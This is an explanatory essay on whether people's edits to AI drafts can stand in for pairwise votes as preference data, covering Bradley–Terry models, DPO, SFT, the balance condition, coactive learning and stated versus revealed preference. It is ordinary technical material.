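# Can people's edits replace their votes as preference data for AI?

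## What an edit and a vote each record

Developers train a language model first on a very large body of text and then on preference data, which is evidence about which outputs people want. Much of this data comes from pairwise votes (or A/B votes), in which a person reads two outputs for the same request and says which is better. People also edit what a model wrote and use the result. These edits accumulate in email programs, word processors and coding tools without anyone paying for them, so researchers have asked whether they could replace votes for training and comparing models.

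Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for an email to the landlord about a broken boiler. In the draft, the tenant changes "I hope you are well" to "The heating has failed again" and "Please reply at your earliest convenience" to "Please reply by Friday", then sends the email. Separately, an annotator compares two drafts written for the same request and votes for the second.

The tenant's record contains a context $x$ (the request and anything else the assistant could see), the output $y$ and the edited output $y'$. The annotator's record contains the context, two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label that names the winner. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) also includes drafts that the user leaves unchanged, which it calls empty edits and writes as $y' = y$. A vote can record more than which output won. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course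 on training from human feedback, shows an 8-point scale from the early Claude models that forced annotators to favor one output, and a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle. Almost everyone reduces these ratings to a winner and a loser before training.

### What training takes from each

Votes usually go into a reward model, a network that reads a context and an output and returns a single score. Training adjusts it until the outputs people prefer get the higher scores. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use in this form:

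$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training makes the recorded votes as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. Adding ten points to every output's score for one request would not change the predictions, so a reward model trained on votes learns how outputs to the same request compare, not whether any of them is good.

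Reinforcement learning can then push the language model towards outputs that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

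where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ controls how far the first may move from the second. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a ratio of probabilities standing where the score stood.

Misra and colleagues analyse three ways to train a model on an edit. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the edited version by raising the average of $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$. The model learns to write the tenant's final email when given such a request, and SFT doesn't use the original draft.

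Another way is to keep both texts as an edit pair, with $y'$ as the winner and $y$ as the loser. The pair can be used directly to train a reward model or in DPO. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classes the editing of responses as a special case of pairwise comparison. Pairs are preferable to copying because a user may repair a draft only halfway, and a half-repaired email is a poor example to imitate even though it is better than the original. Misra and colleagues also show that edit pairs obey the Bradley–Terry formula if users satisfy an assumption called the balance condition.

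The remaining use turns the edit into a cost by measuring edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) counts it in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. In whole words, the tenant's new opening takes five substitutions, and the new request for a reply takes two substitutions and two deletions, for a total of nine operations, or 0.1 per word of the draft. A model can learn to predict this cost from the context and the draft, and reinforcement learning can reduce it. The count is a crude measure of how bad the draft was. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" takes one operation and may be the only change that mattered, while moving a sound paragraph takes dozens. Lambert complains more broadly that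 the field treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are different kinds of thing.

Training a model to copy an edit assumes much more than pairing the edit with the original draft. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents a framework from robotics that treats each piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set is explicit and has two members, while in a demonstration it is implicit and contains everything the person could have done. An earlier method treated a person's improvement to a robot's movement as a demonstration, but Jeon and colleagues point out that it can also be read as a comparison with the original movement. Similarly, SFT treats the tenant's email as a choice from all possible emails, whereas the edit pair assumes only that the tenant liked it better than the draft, which is easier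 to defend. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implicit set, so a wrong guess about it can lead the learner to wrong conclusions.

### Where the two records differ

An edit pair and a vote can have the same format but come from different people in very different situations. The tenant who edits the message knows that Friday is the deadline. An annotator comparing the two versions doesn't have that information, nor did the model, and the annotator might well find the edited version brusque. Annotators also work from instructions. Lambert lists as open questions whether labels from paid workers carry over to end users, and whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

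Edits and votes also differ in purpose. The tenant edits because they need an email to send. Misra and colleagues argue that because users have this stake in the outcome, one can assume their edits are of reasonable quality, while labels from hired annotators typically need a quality check. This assumption is sensible, but their experiments do not test it because they use language models to simulate users.

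A vote takes one click after reading two texts, but it interrupts what the person was doing, and Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that users rarely give explicit feedback on responses at all. An edit takes more work, but the user was going to do that work anyway. Still, users fix only what seems worth the typing. They are also limited to changes they know how to write. Lambert notes that judging is far easier than writing, and people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could have written neither, so votes can record some preferences that edits can't.

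In the standard recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, people compare two samples from the same model. In an edit pair, only the loser is a model sample, and the winner is the user's revision of it. One advantage is that the two texts differ only where the user saw something to change, whereas two independent drafts differ throughout. But because every winner contains human edits, a reward model might learn to recognise human writing, which would be of little use for ranking two machine drafts.

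Researchers have not settled how much the source of the texts matters for DPO. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that work around the Tülu 3 models in late 2024 suggested DPO needs some outputs from the model being trained. In 2025, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 relied instead on "delta learning", the idea that the gap between winner and loser matters more than their source. They took winners from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and losers from one with 0.6 billion. Edit pairs look more promising if delta learning is right. But DPO can lower the probability of both texts, as long as the loser's falls further, a known quirk that could hurt edit pairs. The two texts in an edit pair may share nine-tenths of their words, and training could plausibly make those shared words less likely.

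Edits and votes may differ most in what they record when a person does nothing. An annotator who skips a pair leaves no label. A tenant who sends the draft unchanged leaves an empty edit, whose meaning depends on how the developer uses it. Under SFT, it counts as a full endorsement, because the model is trained to write the same draft again. If the developer treats edits as a cost to minimize, an empty edit has a cost of zero, the best possible result. As an edit pair, it provides no training signal, because when $y' = y$ the difference inside $\sigma$ is always zero and the loss stays at $\log 2$. A developer whose users leave most drafts unchanged therefore has a lot of positive feedback under the first two methods, but almost no data under the third.

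It is also unclear whether leaving a draft unedited signals approval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying a response, and model an observed copy as a product, $Y = Y^* \cdot T$. Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the response and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act. A copy shows that both are 1. The absence of a copy could mean that the user disliked the response, or that they were satisfied but had no reason to copy it, as in casual conversation. An edit, by contrast, appears only if the user sees a fault and bothers to fix it, so an untouched draft may be excellent, good enough, or about to be discarded. Wang and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities that $Y^* = 1$ and $T = 1$ separately for each response. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimates are right, but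 their tests start from datasets of explicit ratings and only simulate missing feedback.

Gao and colleagues met a version of the same difficulty with CIPHER, a method that asks a language model to describe in words the preference behind each edit, for use in later prompts. When a user changes little or nothing, CIPHER skips that step and stores the description it used to write the draft. If the language model were asked to explain an empty edit, it would answer that the user has no preference, when the draft already matched what the user wanted.

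### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which one can infer from what people do when the result matters to them. On the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person reveals X to be at least as good as Y by choosing X from a set that also contains Y. The tenant's email fits this definition because the tenant could have sent the unedited draft with no further effort but chose to edit it. The result also matters to the tenant, who has to deal with the landlord's reaction.

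All of this depends on the tenant needing the email. Someone who edits the same draft as an exercise shows what they think a good editor would do, which is closer to a stated preference. Economists have found that people's hypothetical answers differ from answers they must act on, and *Demand and willingness-to-pay for bed nets in Tanzania* treats this difference as established. Paid editing on instruction falls in between. Somebody may use the edited text, but the client's guidelines set the standard, and an editor who returns a text unchanged may seem to have done nothing for the money. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-4 to simulate users in their experiments. When told to edit, it always made changes, even to drafts that already satisfied the preference it was simulating, so they had to ask it first whether the draft needed any. Although GPT-4 is not a person,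 an instruction to edit could plausibly lead paid editors to make unnecessary changes too.

Some votes aren't purely stated preferences either. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to their own question, and a user who picks the one to continue with has some stake in the choice. Researchers also use the terms "stated" and "revealed" loosely. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compares how much 1,396 participants said seven attributes of responses mattered to them with the same people's ratings of 29,347 responses. It calls the ratings revealed preferences, but under the stricter definition they are stated preferences too, unless the participants needed the responses for something.

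One practical advantage of stated preferences, such as votes, is that researchers can collect them before a product is available. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* explains that in health care, researchers can observe real choices only among products that people can already get. Similarly, an AI developer can ask people to vote on an unreleased model's output, but can't collect users' edits until people start working with the model.

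### Three tests of substitution

"Can edits replace votes?" covers at least three questions, and their answers can differ. The agreement test checks whether the edit and the vote pick the same winner from a pair of outputs, for instance by having people vote between the draft and the edited version without knowing which is which. The transfer test checks whether a model trained on one signal can predict the other on new pairs. The decision test checks whether a company choosing between whole systems would pick the same one using edits as it would using votes.

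An early agreement test used clicks in place of edits. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) took records of 16 students' Google searches and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. They then scored the original and rearranged lists using relevance rankings from five assessors. The rearranged list was better on about 60% of queries, worse on about 10%, and no different on the other 30%, mostly because the student's clicks had left the order unchanged. The agreement rate is therefore about 60% if the ties are counted and about 86% if they are excluded. Anyone measuring agreement with edits must also choose whether to count empty edits.

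Even when voters agree with users' edits, a reward model trained on those edits may not predict votes on other comparisons. Suppose users mainly correct typing errors, and voters prefer the corrected version 95% of the time. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to penalise typing errors. It can do little better than chance at choosing between two drafts that have no typing errors, even if one leaves out half of what the user asked for.

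Edits can agree with votes on most requests and still favor a different system, or disagree with them often and favor the same one. Suppose systems A and B each answer the same 1,000 requests, and the draft that users edit less counts as the winner by edits. Voters prefer A on 520 requests, and edits agree with votes on 900 of the 1,000. But A tends to write long drafts that users trim, so 80 of the 100 disagreements take a win away from A and only 20 give it one. A therefore wins only 460 requests by edits, and the company ships B. If voters instead prefer A on 600 requests and edits disagree with votes on a random 30% of all 1,000, agreement falls to 70%, but A still wins about 540 requests by edits and the company ships A, as the votes would recommend. Errors that mostly favor one system can therefore distort the choice more than a larger number of random errors.

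A ranking of a few systems may not show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language models, acting as judges, with human votes on 4,000 contests among nine systems. The rank correlations imply that, of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges ordered about two pairs differently from the human ranking, two judges about six, and the last judge about fifteen. All five results fell within the range that random errors at each judge's own error rate would produce, so the rankings alone could not separate random disagreement from systematic disagreement.

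The choice of systems also matters. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, points out that a high rank correlation is easier to reach with a large and varied set of systems, even for a judge that cannot tell the best ones apart. Adding a few plainly bad models to a decision test would likewise make edits look more useful than they are, since a developer usually has to choose between two good models.

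## When theory says an edit is equivalent to a vote

Edit pairs could replace votes in training a reward model if they followed the Bradley–Terry formula with the same scores as votes. The balance condition of Misra and colleagues guarantees that edit pairs follow the formula, but not that the scores match, and simple examples show that they can differ.

### From edits to scores

Take a single request, so that the context $x$ can be left out. The assistant writes draft $y$ with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, and the user turns it into $y'$ with probability $q(y' \mid y)$. The distribution $q$ describes the user's habits, including the chance $q(y \mid y)$ of leaving the draft alone. The expected edit cost of a draft is the average edit distance $\Delta$ over everything the user might do with it:

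$$c(y) = \sum_{y'} q(y' \mid y)\,\Delta(y, y')$$

A draft that the user leaves alone half the time, and otherwise changes in six places, has an expected cost of 3.

Misra and colleagues then define a target model, which keeps the expected cost low without straying far from the model that wrote the drafts. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The best compromise is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-c(y)/\beta}$$

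where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Compared with the original model, the target model writes lightly edited drafts more often and heavily edited drafts less often.

The balance condition ties the user's habits to this target:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid y)}{q(y \mid y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}$$

If the target model would write $y'$ four times as often as $y$, the user must be four times as likely to turn $y$ into $y'$ as to turn $y'$ into $y$.

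The rest is a short calculation. The texts $y$ and $y'$ form an edit pair when the assistant writes $y$ and the user turns it into $y'$, which makes $y'$ the winner, or when the assistant writes $y'$ and the user turns it into $y$, which makes $y$ the winner. The odds in favor of $y'$ are therefore

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\cdot\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)} = e^{(c(y)-c(y'))/\beta}$$

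The first equality uses the balance condition. The second substitutes the formula for $\pi^*$, and both $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel. Converting the odds to a probability gives

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with $-c(y)/\beta$ as the score. The version in the body of the paper mistakenly drops the $1/\beta$ in its last line, but a lemma in the appendix correctly keeps it. Suppose the expected costs are 3 for $y$ and 1 for $y'$. With $\beta = 1$, $y'$ wins 88% of the edit pairs that contain these two texts. With $\beta = 2$, it wins 73%, but the formula without $1/\beta$ would still give 88%.

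### What the balance condition asks of users

Misra and colleagues describe one kind of user who satisfies the condition. Suppose there are ten possible outputs, all equally far apart in edit distance and equally likely as drafts. Half the time, the user replaces the draft with the best output, and the other half, the user picks one of the ten at random. The condition then holds if $\beta$ is about a fifth of the edit distance between two outputs. But when the draft is already the best output, this user replaces it with a worse one 45% of the time.

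The balance condition requires some backward editing of this kind. If a user turned $y$ into $y'$ but never $y'$ into $y$, the left side of the condition would be infinite, while the right side is finite for any two texts that the assistant might write. A great deal of ordinary editing goes in only one direction and therefore breaks the condition. For example, someone might correct "recieve" to "receive" and never do the reverse, or a tenant might always add a deadline to a letter and never remove one.

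One-way edits are still good evidence that the new text is better, but we can't tell from them how much better, because the edited version wins every time. Without any other restraint, training would keep pushing the two scores apart.

Bradley–Terry training produces scores even when the data break its assumptions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that these scores predict preferences as close to those in the data as any scores can, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The fit can still be poor. If users turned greeting A into B, B into C and C into A equally often, all three greetings would get equal scores. The reward model would then predict a 50% chance that either greeting in a pair is preferred, even though users always edited that pair in the same direction.

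The same paper shows that learning is faster when preferences are clear and when the comparisons connect many different responses. Edit pairs often express clear preferences, but they connect fewer responses because an edit links a draft to its own revision and seldom to another draft.

### When less editing is not a preference

Even a user who satisfies the balance condition can produce edit pairs that disagree with votes. Suppose an assistant writes a long and a short version of an email equally often, and the user values them equally. Cutting is easier than adding, so the user turns the long version into the short one 30% of the time, but the short version into the long one only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 long and 1,000 short drafts, the log will contain 300 edits that shorten and 50 that lengthen. The short version wins 86% of these edit pairs, even though the same user's votes would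 split evenly.

This user satisfies the balance condition. If the edit distance between the versions is $d$, the expected amount of editing is $0.30d$ for the long version and $0.05d$ for the short one. Setting $\beta$ to about $0.14d$ gives odds of $e^{0.25/0.14}$, or about 6, as in the log. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore describes the edit pairs correctly. But its score measures only how little editing each version is likely to receive, and should not be read as a measure of how much the user values each version.

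The result also depends on what the assistant writes. If it wrote the long version nine times as often as the short one, the same user would shorten 540 of every 2,000 drafts and lengthen 10, a ratio of 54 to 1. Votes between the two versions would still split evenly. The balance condition would then hold only if $\beta$ fell from $0.14d$ to about $0.06d$, even though the user's habits had not changed. With more than two possible outputs, adjusting $\beta$ alone will usually not be enough. Because $\pi^*$ contains $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the condition depends on the model being edited as well as on the user. Translators' post-edits raise a similar concern, since they correct the output of one particular system.

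### When editing isn't worth the effort

Suppose a user edits only when the improvement is worth more than the effort. One draft has the wrong tone throughout. The user values it at 4 and could raise that to 10 by rewriting it, but the rewrite would take 8 units of effort for a gain of 6, so the user sends it unchanged. Another draft, which the user values at 7, has a single wrong date. Correcting the date takes one unit of effort and raises the value to 10, so the user makes the edit.

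A voter with the same values would prefer the draft with the wrong date, 7 to 4. Edit distance ranks the drafts in the opposite order, because the user makes no edits to the one with the wrong tone and one edit to the one with the wrong date. SFT would teach the model the bad tone, and the edit pair would teach it only that the right date is better than the wrong one. This user also violates the balance condition, since nobody puts effort into making a text worse. Leaving a draft unedited shows only that no available improvement was worth the effort.

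The framework of Jeon and colleagues, which treats feedback as a choice among options, helps to separate value from effort. In its formula, better options are exponentially more likely:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of option $i$, and their constant for how reliably the person picks the best option is set to 1. For a vote, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If an edit is treated as a comparison with the draft, the formula has the same form but gives the probability that the user edits the draft rather than leaving it alone. Misra and colleagues instead compare edits in one direction with edits in the other. Under Jeon and colleagues' interpretation, the 70% of long drafts that the user left alone also count as evidence.

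Their formula has no term for effort, but it is easy to subtract the effort $e$ from the value of the edited text:

$$P(\text{edit}) = \sigma\big(v(y') - v(y) - e\big)$$

Applied to the long and short emails, this gives two equations, one for the 30% and one for the 5%. There are three unknowns: the difference in value between the versions, the effort of cutting and the effort of lengthening. Many combinations fit the same log equally well:

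| Value of short minus long | Effort to cut | Effort to lengthen | Votes for the short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 2.94 | 50% |
| 1.05 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 74% |
| −0.50 | 0.35 | 3.44 | 38% |

The last column assumes that voters share the user's values and follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The same record of edits is compatible with a clear majority for the short version, an even split, or a majority for the long one, depending on how tiring it is to write more. Collecting more edits of the same kind would not help tell these cases apart, but collecting votes on a sample of the same pairs would, because voters don't have to type anything.

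Overlooking one of the user's options can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose that, after subtracting effort, the edited text is worth 2 more than the draft, and writing the email from scratch in another program is worth 3 more than the draft. Under the formula, the user edits the draft 26% of the time, sends it unchanged 4% of the time and writes a new email 70% of the time. If the log records both sending the draft unchanged and writing a new email as "no edit", a developer who assumes the user could only edit the draft or send it unchanged will conclude that the edited text is worth about 1 less than the draft.

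Jeon and colleagues also suggest treating the kind of feedback a person gives as a choice. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, which suggests that switching it off was the better response. A writing tool could likewise take account of whether the user edited a draft, asked for another or closed the window.

The framework lets a developer use both edits and votes. If each piece of feedback depends only on the person's values, a learner can multiply the probabilities of the edits and the votes, with a separate reliability constant for each kind. Jeon and colleagues also simulated a learner that chose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were the most informative early on, when the learner had little information, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments.

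### How much each training method can learn

For each of the three ways to train on edits, Misra and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the target model, measured by the expected amount of editing plus the penalty for straying. Even a perfect result would therefore guarantee only that people edit the model's responses little, not how they would vote on them.

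For SFT, the bound depends on $\gamma$, a lower limit on the chance that the user turns any draft into the best output. Under the balance condition, each round of editing reduces the total variation distance between the assistant's drafts and the target model by at least a fraction $\gamma$. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the drafts start 0.5 away from the target and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the edited texts are at most 0.4 away. SFT trains the model to imitate the edited texts, so the remaining distance can persist however many edits are used.

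One remedy is to repeat the process, with users editing the retrained model's drafts and the developer training on the new edits. In this example, five rounds would reduce the gap to 0.16 or less, plus any error from limited data. Misra and colleagues analyse such a procedure but do not run it.

The bound for DPO does not contain $\gamma$, so half-finished edits do no harm in themselves. The error can approach zero with enough edit pairs, and halving it takes about four times as many. This depends on the balance condition and on coverage, meaning that the logged pairs must reveal the mistakes the trained model could make. The number of pairs needed also rises steeply if the model can express very large differences in score, because the logistic curve is almost flat at its ends, where a large change in score barely alters the predicted preference.

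Learning from edit distance needs no balance condition, but the original assistant must have written enough of the outputs that the target model favors, and the edit distance must be simple enough to predict from the data. Misra and colleagues analyse a version that also assumes the highest plausible edit distance for each output, to guard against drafts that seem to need little editing only because the log contains few like them. They call this impractical to compute in general, and they left the method out of their experiments.

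### Training on simulated edits

The experiments used two tasks from Gao and colleagues, summarising articles and writing emails. Each article came from one of four domains, and each domain had its own set of user preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which saw the article but not the preferences. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited the assistant's drafts to fit the preferences.

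Misra and colleagues simulated two types of user. A strong user applied every preference for the domain, while a weak user applied a random selection each time, which made $\gamma$ smaller. Each type produced 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training. The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 new requests, always with the strong user, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The results are average edit distances divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better:

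| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The SFT results fit the theory. On summaries, training with SFT on the strong user's edits cut editing by more than 40%, while training on the weak user's edits hardly reduced it. DPO did better than SFT when the edits came from the weak user, as the bounds suggest.

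DPO's result on summaries with the strong user is harder to explain. The trained model's drafts needed more editing than the untrained model's, 1.08 against 0.95, where a figure above 1 means the user made more word-level changes than the draft had words. The same happened when Llama 3.3 70B replaced that user for testing, with 0.97 after DPO against 0.85 before any training. The theory doesn't rule this out, since coverage may have been poor or the simulated user may have broken the balance condition, but Misra and colleagues measured neither.

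DPO itself may be part of the problem. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, so the researchers cut off every method's output once it had repeated 200 characters in a row. Adding the SFT objective to DPO lowered the figure for these summaries to 0.21, perhaps because SFT keeps the probability of the edited text from falling, as it can under DPO alone.

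The last row of the table comes from an algorithm that tried the different trained models during the 200 test requests and increasingly used whichever needed the least editing. It wasn't the best in any column, but its largest shortfall against the best method was about as small as the combined objective's. A small worst-case shortfall is useful to a developer who doesn't know what kind of users to expect.

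These experiments show that training on a simulated user's edits can reduce that user's later editing, sometimes by a lot. They included no votes and no agreement, transfer or decision test, so they cannot show whether people would vote for the outputs that Qwen left unedited.

### Coactive learning

Coactive learning, an older theory that Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced in 2012, makes much weaker assumptions about the user. The system presents an output and the user returns a better one, which need not be the best. The user's habits don't have to satisfy a balance condition, and backward edits are unnecessary. The theory measures feedback by $\alpha$, the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves. If a draft is worth 4 to the user, the edited version is worth 7 and the best possible text is worth 10, then $\alpha = 0.5$.

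Their simplest algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each output by a list of numerical features and keeps a weight for each feature. It presents the output with the highest weighted total. When the user returns an improved version, the algorithm adds the improved version's features to the weights and subtracts those of its own output. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after $T$ rounds

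$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

Regret is the difference in value between the best possible output and the one the system presented. $R$ limits the size of the feature lists, and $w_*$ contains the user's true weights. The slack $\xi_t$ is the amount by which the feedback in round $t$ fell short of the promised improvement. If the feedback never falls short, regret shrinks towards zero. If edits achieve half as much of the possible improvement, the same guarantee needs at most four times as many rounds.

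In simulated searches, weak feedback increased regret by less than the bound allows. Regret with $\alpha = 0.1$ was much less than ten times the regret with $\alpha = 1$, partly because the simulated user often did better than the minimum. In the study of students' Google searches, clicks also gave accurate preferences when the researchers had reversed the results or swapped the top two, and these worse results were easy to improve on.

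This theory measures how much the user values a response, which edit distance does not, so the user who trims long emails for convenience is not a problem for it. If the long and short versions are equally good and neither could be improved, a system that drifts towards short emails has no regret. The system would still predict votes badly, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will predict them well.

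The effort of editing does cause a problem, because users may leave flawed drafts alone. If a draft is worth 8, the best text is worth 10 and the user makes no edit, the slack is $2\alpha$. Dividing by $\alpha$ in the bound gives 2, the full amount by which the draft fell short. The preference perceptron also learns nothing from that round, because the features it adds and subtracts are identical. The system can therefore stop improving once its drafts are just good enough that nobody bothers to edit them, even though a voter could still tell a draft worth 8 from one worth 9.

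*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) compares this kind of feedback with dueling bandits, the standard theory of learning from votes. In dueling bandits, the algorithm picks both outputs, while in coactive learning the user supplies one of them after considering whatever alternatives they like. This gives edits an advantage, because votes can only rank what the system has produced. If a model never includes a deadline in its emails, voters can't choose an email that has one, but an editor can add it.

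*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to language models. It gives a regret bound for learning from edits, although Misra and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no earlier theoretical work on edits. The paper replaces the perceptron with any method that learns from pairs, and the bound depends on how well that method ranks them. Its algorithm uses DPO and updates the model as new pairs arrive.

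Tucker and colleagues compared training on improvements with training on votes, simulating both. They used an expert model, trained beforehand on existing preference data, to score responses. To simulate a vote, they sampled two responses from the model in training and picked the one the expert scored higher. To simulate a user's improvement, they sampled several responses from the expert and chose the one that scored above the model's own response by the smallest margin. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the untrained ones. On summaries, it preferred the trained model 67% of the time after training on improvements and 56% after training on votes. On a general assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%.

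The improvements also held up when many of the labels were wrong. In one version, when none of the expert's responses beat the model's, the researchers returned a worse one and labelled it as better. The share of wrong labels eventually passed 35% on summaries and 45% on the assistant task, but the win rates hardly changed.

This comparison favors edits in two ways. First, the improved texts were complete responses from a stronger model, so they gave the learner examples of expert writing that the votes did not. Tucker and colleagues also simulated something closer to editing, in which the expert rewrote only the last 5 to 20 tokens of a response. The model improved with this feedback too, but they did not compare it with votes. Second, the same reward determined both the improvements and the votes, so the simulated editor and voter had the same preferences. A person who edits a draft for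 their own use may have different preferences from a person who votes on it.

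## How the way of asking changes the answer

Even when the options and the people's values stay the same, the preference a researcher finds depends partly on the form of the question.

### Choosing and matching

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared two ways of asking. One problem concerned road safety in Israel, where traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year. Program X would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and Program Y would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between the programs, about two-thirds picked X.

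In a matching task, other people saw the same figures with one missing, such as the cost of X, and filled in the number that would make the two programs equally good. Someone who writes $40 million thinks X is not worth $55 million, which implies that they prefer Y. Only about 4% of the answers implied a preference for X.

Program X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 per extra life saved. Most people's choices implied that a life was worth more than that, but nearly everyone's matching answers implied that it was worth less.

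The usual explanation is that people choosing between two options look for a reason to prefer one. "It saves more lives" is a good reason, and it spares them from working out what a life is worth in money. That reason isn't enough in a matching task, where people fill in a missing cost to make the options equal, because they have to give a number that balances lives against dollars. People therefore give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching, which psychologists call the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found the same contrast across more kinds of task, with ratings falling between choices and matching. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the effect comes from the goal of the task, because the main attribute counts for more when people are trying to tell options apart than when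 they are trying to make them equal.

A vote between two outputs is a choice. Editing is somewhat like matching, because the editor has to produce an answer and decide how far to go. For example, a tenant who wants a short email that still describes the fault trades length against detail, and stops cutting when the next cut would lose more than it gains. If the likeness holds, votes should give more weight than edits to whatever people think matters most, perhaps accuracy, and less to things like length and tone.

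The analogy is weak in places. In matching, the goal of making two options equal seems to reduce the main attribute's weight, but an editor wants the new text to be better than the old one. Matching also lets people change only one number, while an editor can change anything. And someone who corrects a wrong date and ignores everything else is using the same simple rule as someone who picks the program that saves more lives. To test the analogy, researchers could have the same people edit drafts and vote between drafts that differ in accuracy and length, then compare how much weight those two attributes get in each task.

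### Stated choices and actual choices

An annotator who votes on emails they will never send is making a hypothetical choice. Economists call the gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research, including three meta-analyses, on how much people say they would pay for something, in which the median bias ranged from 25% to 300%. If people overstate by that much, someone who would actually pay $10 will say they would pay between $12.50 and $40.

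Discrete choice experiments are closer to votes. Participants choose among a few hypothetical options, usually about ten times. Researchers use the answers to estimate how much each attribute matters, and can then predict what participants will choose in real life. Quaife and colleagues searched for health studies that checked such predictions and found eight published or presented by August 2015, six of which had enough data to combine.

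Across 844 real choices, the predictions were right 75% of the time. They correctly identified 88% of the people who took up a treatment or service, but only 34% of those who declined. These figures imply that about three-quarters of people accepted, so predicting that everyone would accept would have been right about as often. On a combined measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experiments' predictions scored 0.60. That score may be too high, because the studies often lost track of some participants, and people who had accepted may have been easier to follow up.

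The main error, then, was expecting people to accept outputs that they then refused. An ordinary pairwise vote is even more prone to this error because voters can't refuse both outputs, so the winning draft may be one that the voter would have rewritten before sending.

### Same tastes at a different scale

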